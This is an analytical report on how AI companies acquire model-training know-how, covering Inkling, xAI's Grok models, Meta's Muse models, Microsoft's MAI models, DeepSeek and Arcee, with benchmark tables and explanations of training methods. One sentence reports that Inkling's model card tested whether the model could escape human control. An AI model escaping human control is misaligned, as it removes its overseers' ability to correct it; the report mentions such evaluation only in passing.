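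Inkling is a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. Its design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. In its announcement, Thinking Machines Lab calls the model the company's "first major training effort" and says it was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took and less than a tenth of the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. Post-training started with examples generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training compute then went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Its scores on a set of reasoning tests rose steadily throughout.

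The team also changed parts of the usual recipe, such as how the network represents each word's position. Raschka points out that the company published no experiments isolating these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they helped.

The table gives some results from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had been the best American open model. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open model, and the last two models are closed.

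| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 54.3% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 64.6% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% | 89.5% | 84.6% |
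| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1238 | 1164 | 1514 | 1748 | 1760 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 63.5% |

Some of these figures come from the developers and some from outside testers, and Thinking Machines ran Terminal-Bench with its own software, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Inkling beats the two closed models only at following instructions. It is furthest behind in programming and long tasks, where the leaders had advanced most in the previous year.

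Thinking Machines said in its announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt. According to the model card, tests of whether Inkling could escape human control found it "materially below frontier capabilities". Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points, three more than Nemotron. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from the same week, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 and Grok 4.5 54. On Epoch's index, Inkling was about nine months behind.

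Inkling-Small did about as well as Inkling with under a third of the active parameters. The company was already training larger models when Inkling came out, but by late November it had followed Inkling only with a small model, Inkling 2 Mini.

### After the founders left xAI

If know-how arrives with experienced people, it should also leave with them. xAI is the clearest test, because it lost every co-founder except Musk. Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024, and Szegedy and Babuschkin left in 2025. By 11 February 2026, six of the twelve co-founders had left, according to Fortune (2026), including Ba and Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team. The last two others left in March, including Manuel Kroiss, who had run pretraining.

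It is hard to blame the decline of xAI's models on the departures, because half of the founding group was still there in February 2026, when the company's lag on Epoch's index reached 10.1 months, up from 2.8 months in July 2025. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models, so weak results may have driven people out as much as the departures weakened the results. In March, as another founder left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He also conceded that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

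On 12 August, xAI released Grok 4.6, which scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models. The score was 23 points above that of Grok 4.3, which xAI had been offering a few months before. Less than five months before the release, The Next Web had concluded that no amount of money could rebuild a research culture after the people who made it had left.

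xAI had lost an experienced team, and part of its recovery came from buying another. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February, and the merged business, now SpaceXAI, trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, the maker of a popular tool for programmers. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, describes it as the first model the two companies trained together. By August SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, according to 9to5Mac. Cursor brought records of how programmers work with AI. Its staff had also already built a coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder.

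Scale alone cannot explain the improvement. Grok 4.5 used a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, about half the size of Grok 4's. But nobody outside the company has said when xAI began to pretrain that base. If it was before March, Kroiss's team did some of the work and the founders' know-how still went into the model.

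The founders may also have lost access to much of the knowledge they had relied on, which remained in software, training logs, saved models and the memories of colleagues who stayed. xAI seems not to have valued its existing software highly. According to 凤凰网, Musk has said that a team spent six to eight months rewriting in C and C++ everything xAI uses to train and run models, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. He expects later models to benefit gradually. The rewrite might have been worth doing for speed alone, but a new team would also rewrite old code that it found hard to maintain.

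Grok 4.6 was near the top in August, but within four months it was below the middle of its price class. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives it 31 points, against a median of 43 for models that cost more than a dollar per million tokens. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since the summer, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still not out on 7 December. In November he said that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he guessed Grok 5 would pass in two or three months.

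A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the delay. xAI is training Grok 5 on Colossus II, which also supplies Anthropic under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than the whole of the original Colossus. SpaceXAI may need the income, but a company that rents so many chips to the rival it trails probably lacks something other than compute. The delayed work is a very large pretraining run, the kind of work its departed head of pretraining used to lead.

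Thinking Machines lost Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz to OpenAI in January 2026, the month in which, by Schulman's account, its small team began building Inkling's post-training. Two of the three had led post-training for GPT-4o. The company still finished the model in six months, and by July it again had about 200 staff, according to The Next Web (2026). It may have been able to finish because Schulman and Weng had stayed. It is not known whether Inkling would have been better if the others had stayed too.

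### How much the founders' experience explains

By 2023, a company could train its first model quickly without experienced founders. DeepSeek, which had few people from leading laboratories, released its first model in November of that year, within months of its founding, when LLaMA and much of its recipe were already public. Anthropic's quick start is stronger evidence that experience helped, because there was far less to copy in 2021. EleutherAI, working from published papers in the same period, took 18 months to reach 20 billion parameters, while Anthropic took 11 months to reach 52 billion. But Anthropic had money, and EleutherAI spent much of the time waiting for donated GPUs.

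All four companies had money as well as experienced founders. Investors backed Anthropic, Mistral and Thinking Machines before any of them had a product, and Musk could pay for xAI's start himself. People also remember these four because they released something. Ashish Vaswani, a lead author of the transformer paper, helped found Adept and then Essential AI, and neither appears among the developers near the frontier.

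These companies' first models were weak despite their founders' experience. Grok-1 and Thinking Machines' Inkling were both well behind the best models of their day, and Mistral's first model was small. Mistral then took 10 months to come within half a year of the frontier, and xAI took 15 months to get from Grok-1 to Grok 3. xAI spent part of that time waiting for chips, since it trained Grok 3 on at least five times as many as Grok-2. But Thinking Machines had the most recent knowledge and $2 billion, and its first model still trailed by nine months. This suggests that the founders did not bring everything they needed with them and had to learn some of it by training a first model.

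After their first two years, Mistral kept its founders but had few chips, and it fell steadily behind. xAI lost its founders but had plenty of chips, and it caught up again within months, though it has struggled to keep up since. The original team seems to matter most at the start, when a company has no code, no data and nobody else to ask. After that, a company can replace even its whole founding group, but it still needs an experienced team and the money to buy one.

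## Established companies that brought in new teams

Meta and Microsoft already had chips, money and data centres when each hired a new team to build large language models. Much of this stayed in place while the staff changed, so comparing each company's models before and after the hiring shows the effect of new people more clearly than a start-up's history does.

### Llama 4

Meta had led in open models for most of 2023 and 2024. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, both mixtures of experts. The larger, Maverick, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Meta also announced a third model, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, but never released it.

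Llama 4 was "widely panned as a dud", according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta had announced that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on a leaderboard where users vote on answers, but the company had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using special versions. Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions, which a Meta executive denied on X, according to Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

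Meta had plenty of chips. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2024 that it was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions for Behemoth's failure. Meta had used a form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, that reduces computation by splitting long texts into blocks, but this made it harder for the model to reason across the boundaries. It had also changed its method of assigning tokens to experts partway through the run, and switched to text from its own web crawler, which it had trouble cleaning. If this account is right, training three earlier generations of Llama had not taught Meta to test carefully enough before and during a large run.

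### The people Meta hired

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its own chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages, including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

Zuckerberg's 30 June memo announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs named eleven of these recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a speech start-up. Several had worked on the newest methods. Trapit Bansal had helped start OpenAI's work on reasoning models, and Jack Rae had led DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla projects before working on pretraining and reasoning for Gemini. In July Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, the lab's chief scientist.

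Meta also cut about 600 jobs in its AI divisions in October 2025, but spared the new group building its next model. The comparison is therefore between two partly different organisations. Some of the staff who had built Llama were still there to explain the company's systems to the newcomers.

### Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the new team's first model on 8 April and said the team had rebuilt the company's AI software "from the ground up" in nine months, faster than any of Meta's earlier development cycles. Meta kept the model small to test its methods before training anything larger. Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model.

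Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's model 52 points, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access, but Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, which matters after the Llama 4 affair. The release cut Meta's lag behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index to 4.6 months. None of the four start-ups with experienced founders got that close within nine months of being founded. They first had to find chips and set up data centres, which Meta already had.

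The improvement was uneven. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was behind on programming and on long tasks with tools. It did best on a difficult health benchmark, where it scored 42.8 percent and beat all its rivals. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health training data, so that result may show what a company can buy from outside experts more than what its researchers knew about training.

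### The claim of ten times less compute

Meta says in its technical post that its new pretraining recipe can reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". It trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to the results, and compared the compute each recipe needs to reach a given level of performance.

Meta did not publish its formula, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a model discussed below, uses a common one:

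*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *E*

*L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, while *A* and *α* describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The developer estimates *A*, *α* and *E* from the small models, then solves for the compute needed to reach a chosen loss:

*C* = (*A* / (*L* − *E*))^(1/*α*)

The gain in efficiency is the old recipe's *C* divided by the new recipe's. If both recipes have the same *α* and *E*, the gain is the same for models of every size. Otherwise, it depends on the loss the developer chooses, and a result from small models may not hold for large ones.

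Meta's published figures for Maverick, 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens, imply about 2.2 × 10^24 training operations. If the new recipe needs a tenth of that, it would use about 2.2 × 10^23, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can't check this. Maverick is also an awkward baseline because Meta trained it partly on Behemoth's outputs, and the 2.2 × 10^24 operations exclude Behemoth's training. Including it would make the new recipe look even better.

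### How much the new team added

Part of the tenfold gain would have come without new staff, because methods were improving everywhere. The estimate of shared progress by Mertens and colleagues, about 3.5-fold a year, gives a rough way to subtract this. Llama 4 and Muse Spark came out 12 months apart, so:

10 / 3.5 ≈ 2.9

That leaves a factor of about three for whatever was particular to Meta, including its new team. Meta said "over" an order of magnitude, so the factor could be larger. It also depends heavily on which of the MIT estimates of shared progress one uses:

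| Basis for the estimate of shared progress | Over the study's span of about 20 months | Over 12 months | Left over from Meta's tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| All models, on a mathematics test | 11-fold | 4.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 122 models from the ten main developers | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 6.1-fold |
| The 61 largest of those 122 | 51-fold | 11-fold | none |

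Maverick would belong in the row for the largest models, which leaves no contribution to attribute to the new team. But that row is based on only 61 models, and the row above it depends on a period effect that could easily be due to chance. A threefold contribution is a reasonable middle guess, with a plausible range from nothing to about sixfold.

The two measures are not strictly comparable. Meta measured only pretraining, using small models and a performance level it chose itself. The MIT study scored finished models, whose results also reflect post-training. It excluded reasoning models like Muse Spark, and the period it covered ended just before the year in question.

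Llama 4 was also an unusually bad starting point. By the MIT estimates, one company's models vary so much in efficiency that going from a poor model to a typical one could easily bring a threefold improvement. The old team might have made some of that improvement by avoiding its earlier mistakes. Because Meta had fallen behind what other developers had published, it could also have gained more than a year's worth of progress from their work.

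Even so, a threefold gain is worth a lot to a company that spends billions on training. It is also close to OpenAI's advantage over Meta across all models, which is about 2.2-fold in the MIT regression, although the figure for OpenAI is very uncertain. Recruits from OpenAI could therefore have produced a gain of this size by bringing Meta up to OpenAI's standard, without inventing anything.

### The later Muse models

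Meta released new models every month or two after June 2026. The table gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. The index changed twice, so only the scores from July to September are on roughly the same scale.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | fourth |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | 9 points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 54 | 7 points behind the leader |
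| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 62 | third |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 44 | 14 points behind the leader |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) rescored the April model at 43 on the revised index, so Meta gained eight points in three months and another 11 by September. Part of the last gain came from a setting that lets the model reason for longer, which Meta then offered only to selected partners. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) attributes some of the model's practical improvements to months of use by outside developers.

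Muse Wonder was a much larger project. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained it and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on larger base models at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. By October, Meta had changed its chips as well as its people, so a comparison with Llama 4 no longer shows the effect of the new team alone.

The results for Meta's new models depended on who tested them. On paper, they matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not Claude Opus 5.5, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026). Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60 percent of the weight. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on it and Muse Wonder 44, though Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine component tests, on PDF documents. Open-weight developers also lost ground in the revision,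 with their gap to the leader growing from 3 points to 12. Developers may have lost ground because they had trained towards public benchmarks or because the new tests are harder.

Meta ran its own check for this problem by comparing scores on the kinds of task it had trained for with scores on kinds it had not. For a given score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model. If so, a new team can quickly improve a small model on the tasks it targets, but wider ability still takes a large pretraining run.

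### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft hired an experienced team more than a year before Meta did, but took much longer to produce a strong model. The team came from Inflection AI, a start-up that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had set up in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Simonyan had co-written the Chinchilla paper.

Inflection released its first model in June 2023 and raised $1.3 billion that month. Inflection-2 followed in November, trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10^25 operations. In early March 2024 the company said its next version, Inflection-2.5, reached 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance using 40 percent of the compute. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

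Microsoft AI, the division that Suleyman now led, released its first large model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The model was trained on about 15,000 H100s and ranked 13th on the leaderboard based on user votes. Microsoft AI released its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026, 27 months after the move. It describes the model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, on many tests. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can make changes to real software. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored about the same a month later.

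The division does not seem to have used much compute for the model, which has 35 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than Inflection, then a start-up, said it had used for Inflection-2 two and a half years earlier.

The most likely reason for the delay is that Microsoft did not need its own frontier model and for a long time was not free to build one. It had rights to OpenAI's models and sold them to its customers. Meta had no such supplier and so had more reason to hurry. Suleyman has said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 less than eight months later, similar to the nine months Meta took.

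The Inflection team's knowledge may also have gone out of date. The team joined Microsoft six months before OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody on it had built one at Inflection. Meta's recruits came from laboratories that had already built reasoning models. According to press reports, Microsoft hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025, and MAI-Thinking-1 took about 11 months from then.

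Microsoft AI also chose a slower route by training its model without other developers' outputs, although it acknowledges in its report that imitating another model can build capabilities faster. It did borrow published designs, including the pattern of attention layers in Google's Gemma 3. So the difference between Meta and Microsoft is weak evidence about the quality of their recruits.

### Xiaomi

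The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, in April 2025. In November Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, announced that she had joined Xiaomi's AI team. A month later the company released MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active.

The date a hire is announced doesn't reliably show when that person's know-how reached the company. Xiaomi went from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 309-billion-parameter one in under eight months, and Luo, whom it hired from a company known for mixture-of-experts models, may have helped. But Xiaomi could hardly have planned, trained and tested the larger model in the month after Luo's announcement. Either she had been working with the team for longer, or her colleagues had done most of the work from published designs, including DeepSeek's.

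### People, management and other developers' papers

Meta replaced its management when it hired researchers, so there is no way to separate the effect of the recruits' knowledge from the effect of giving one group authority over the whole project. The new managers also changed how Meta spent its money. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate engineering organisation to supply its models with better data, and Weiss reports that it drew in engineers and developers to collect data, which some of them found mind-numbing. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new laboratory was also training on the outputs of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which would have helped under any management.

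Papers are less likely to have been the main cause of Meta's recovery, because every developer could read the same ones. xAI and Mistral both fell further behind the frontier while Meta was preparing its recovery. Mistral is a weak comparison because it had far fewer chips than Meta, but xAI had plenty. A year of other people's papers did not keep xAI close to the frontier, so Meta is unlikely to have recovered by using them without the people it had hired.

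## DeepSeek, Arcee and what can be learned from papers

Anthropic, xAI and Meta all began or restarted with people who had already trained large models elsewhere. DeepSeek is the best-known developer that did not, so its record is the best test of how far published work can substitute for that experience. Arcee, an American company with about 30 employees, is a smaller test. It published a report on a 400-billion-parameter model in February 2026.

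### From a hedge fund to V4

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he already ran that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek started without people who had built leading language models, but it had chips that most start-ups could not get, engineers who knew how to run a large cluster, and no outside investors to satisfy.

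In a May 2023 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said he wanted DeepSeek to do research, which he distinguished from replication. Replicating a model takes public papers, open code and a few training runs, he said, while research takes many experiments and costs more.

The table lists DeepSeek's main models. The last column counts six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Date of report | Parameters | Active per token | Tokens in pretraining | Operations |
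|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek's training compute grew twelvefold over these 27 months, or about threefold a year, while compute for the largest runs in the industry grew about fivefold a year.

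DeepSeek LLM stayed close to what others had published. It used nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama, and it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on tests of code, mathematics and reasoning. But published scaling laws disagreed with one another, so DeepSeek's researchers ran their own scaling experiments.

V2 combined two of DeepSeek's own ideas. DeepSeekMoE divides a layer into many small experts, plus a shared one that handles every token. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which makes the model cheaper to run. V2 had 69 percent fewer active parameters than DeepSeek LLM, but training it cost only 42.5 percent less per token, presumably because the experts are spread over many GPUs, which have to exchange data.

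DeepSeek reused both designs in V3 after they had worked in V2. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, an idea that researchers at Meta had published earlier in 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. R1, the reasoning model built on V3, was trained with a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published the year before.

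DeepSeek's much-quoted cost for V3, which Fortune (2026) gives as $5.6 million, covers only the final run. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars. The higher figure probably includes chips that served many projects. Even if it is several times too high, DeepSeek spent far more on getting ready to train V3 than on training it, so V3 depended heavily on the company's own trial and error.

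DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the model keeps V3's settings unless the report mentions a change. V4 also keeps V3's basic mixture-of-experts design, its multi-token prediction and most of its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. DeepSeek credits OpenAI, which had released open-weight models in August 2025, for a way of capping extreme values inside the network. It also adopted hyper-connections, a design by ByteDance researchers.

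DeepSeek could not use hyper-connections as published. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running signal. Hyper-connections carry several such signals side by side, four in V4, and mix them at every layer:

*X*ₗ₊₁ = *B*ₗ*X*ₗ + *C*ₗ*F*(*A*ₗ*X*ₗ)

*X*ₗ holds the signals as they enter layer *l*, *F* is the layer's own calculation, and *A*, *B* and *C* are small sets of mixing weights. V4-Pro has 61 layers, so the signals pass through 61 *B* matrices in a row. If each one enlarges them slightly, they can grow out of control. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers. To prevent this, it allowed no negative numbers in *B* and made every row and column add up to one. Multiplying by such a matrix only averages the signals, so it cannot enlarge them.

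DeepSeek estimates in the report that V4 is three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. Epoch AI's general index puts V4-Pro further behind than that, and further behind than V3 was. Hardware may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei processors. Quartz (2026) reports that their share is not known.

### Whom DeepSeek hired

Liang told 36Kr in July 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The team consisted of new graduates from leading Chinese universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students working as interns, and people a few years out of university. In the 2023 interview he had said that for a long-term project, experience mattered less than ability, creativity and enthusiasm.

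Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their publications. They found 211 of them, 201 with at least one known institution. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the reports on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
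| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. A core group of 31 people had worked on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston found institutions for 28 of them, half of whom had spent part of their careers outside China.

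The study fits Liang's account reasonably well, but it probably links some authors to the wrong institutions because OpenAlex merged them with other people of the same name. Its list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a maker of fuel cells. Zegart and Johnston also count Liang among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his fund in China. Such errors mostly add foreign institutions, so the true share of authors who never left China is probably above 55 percent.

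OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which matter more for training know-how, are not among the 65 American institutions. Google appears once, as a current affiliation in 2025, which fits someone who left DeepSeek better than someone who joined it from Google. The list is drawn from publications, so it would miss an engineer who worked at OpenAI without publishing, but a large group of former employees would probably have left some trace.

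Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were less inexperienced than the press had suggested, because the core group had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 report. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. Citation counts are weak evidence of what people knew when DeepSeek hired them, since many of the citations may be to DeepSeek's own papers. By the time of the update the median had risen to 681, partly because many researchers had cited the company's 2025 work. A well-cited academic may also never have trained a large model.

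Researchers could work with foreign companies without leaving China. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did doctoral research at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The Hoover Institution says that most of the 80 authors with American experience are now in China and brought back methods they learned in the American research system.

A stronger objection is that Chinese employees of the leading AI companies take know-how home with them. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind in early 2025, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI later that year. But both moves came after DeepSeek released V3, and neither man joined DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers could also have learned things from friends at foreign laboratories, which career records would not show, and American developers have accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. Still, the evidence on staff makes DeepSeek the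 clearest known case of a developer that came close to the frontier without hiring a team from one of the leaders.

DeepSeek learned from practice as well as from papers, so its case does not test what reading alone can teach. It had a large cluster from the start and trained a series of models, each a few times bigger than the last in compute or total size. Its staff were veterans by the time they trained V3, and other companies now recruit them for that experience. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 core authors, went to Xiaomi.

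### Arcee and its partners

Arcee started in 2023 by adapting other companies' open models for business customers, and trained its first model from scratch in 2025. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaling ladder of three mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Nano has 6 billion parameters and Trinity Mini has 26 billion, and each was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training it took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, seven times as many as Trinity Mini and four times as many as GPT-3.

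When Arcee released an early version of Trinity Large in January 2026, it said the whole effort had taken six months and cost about $20 million, including salaries. Pretraining the large model took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. By comparison, Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute alone for GPT-3.

Arcee said the model, before much post-training, was comparable to Llama 4 Maverick and to GLM-4.5 from China's Z.ai, which had come out nine and six months earlier. Neither was at the frontier when it was released. So by 2026 a small team could train a large, respectable model cheaply, but the model was well behind the leaders.

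Arcee did not learn from papers alone either. The report lists 23 individual authors, of whom 16 worked for Arcee and seven, including the first two listed, worked for Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect rents out computing power and builds training software, and in 2024 it had trained its own 10-billion-parameter model. The author list also includes the team of DatologyAI, which selects and prepares training data for other companies. Ari Morcos, one of DatologyAI's founders, had been a researcher at DeepMind and Meta.

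These partners gave Arcee a way to acquire know-how besides hiring people and reading papers. Arcee could buy a data team's work instead of recruiting a team from a leading laboratory. This saved time, but Arcee may not have learned how to do the work itself. Prime Intellect's engineers can also use what they learned from Trinity Large on their own models and for other customers.

The team also had to fix some of what it took from papers. Arcee wanted its tokenizer to split long numbers into groups of three digits, counted from the right, because published research had found that this improves arithmetic. It used a search pattern from another paper, but the pattern took minutes to process a single document with a very long string of digits. The team replaced it with three simple steps that give the same result on strings of up to 510 digits.

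### Where the parts came from

New developers reveal a good deal in their reports about whose ideas they used. The table lists credits given by Arcee, Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft AI, along with details of Inkling that Raschka found in its published files and code.

| Component | Published by | Use in later models |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts plus shared ones | DeepSeek, 2024 | Arcee follows the design, with larger experts in Trinity Large. Thinking Machines uses 256 experts and 2 shared ones. |
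| Balancing the load on experts without an extra training penalty | DeepSeek, 2024 | Thinking Machines uses it. Arcee changed it for Trinity Large. Microsoft tested it and found an older method as good. |
| Rules for dividing text before tokenization | DeepSeek, 2024 | Arcee extended them to Thai, Korean and other scripts. |
| Dense first layer, without experts | DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others | Microsoft credits both. |
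| Muon, a rule for updating parameters | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024; tested at large scale by Moonshot, 2025 | Arcee, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek-V4 use it. |
| Query-key normalisation | Academic and Google researchers, 2020–2023 | Arcee, Thinking Machines, Microsoft and DeepSeek-V4 all use it. |
| Mixing local attention layers, which see only nearby tokens, with global ones | Google's Gemma 3 and the Canadian company Cohere, 2025 | Microsoft takes Gemma 3's ratio of five to one. Thinking Machines has the same ratio. Arcee follows Cohere's three to one. |
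| Gated attention | Alibaba, 2025 | Arcee uses it, partly to keep training stable. |
| Compressing the data sent to experts | Nvidia, 2025 | Microsoft uses it. |

Some of these ideas travel very well on paper. Muon, for example, updates a whole matrix of parameters at once. It adds up recent gradients, which show how to reduce the loss, into a matrix *M*. In most such matrices a few directions are much larger than the others, so ordinary updates mostly follow those. Muon makes the update about the same size in every direction. An exact calculation would be slow, so it repeats an approximate one:

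*M* → *aM* + *b*(*MM*ᵀ)*M* + *c*(*MM*ᵀ)²*M*

Each step turns a direction of size *s* into one of size *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. The *DeepSeek-V4* report gives the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and a competent programmer could reproduce the method from half a page. For the first eight steps, *a* is 3.4445, *b* is −4.7750 and *c* is 2.0315, which makes small directions grow quickly. For the last two steps, the values are 2, −1.5 and 0.5. These leave a direction of size 1 unchanged, since 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, and pull nearby sizes towards 1.

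Query-key normalisation is even simpler. Attention scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If the numbers grow during training, the scores can become extremely large. Rescaling both lists before multiplying them prevents this. Sirovatka and colleagues chose the technique for Arcee's model mainly because others had found this growth to be a greater problem with the Muon optimiser, and because the developers of GLM-4.5 had reported that normalisation kept the scores stable throughout a training run.

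DeepSeek's load-balancing method shows how different readers used the same paper. Each expert has a bias that makes the model choose it more or less often. After every training step, the method changes the bias by a fixed amount, *γ*:

*b*ᵢ → *b*ᵢ + *γ* × sign(*n̄* − *n*ᵢ)

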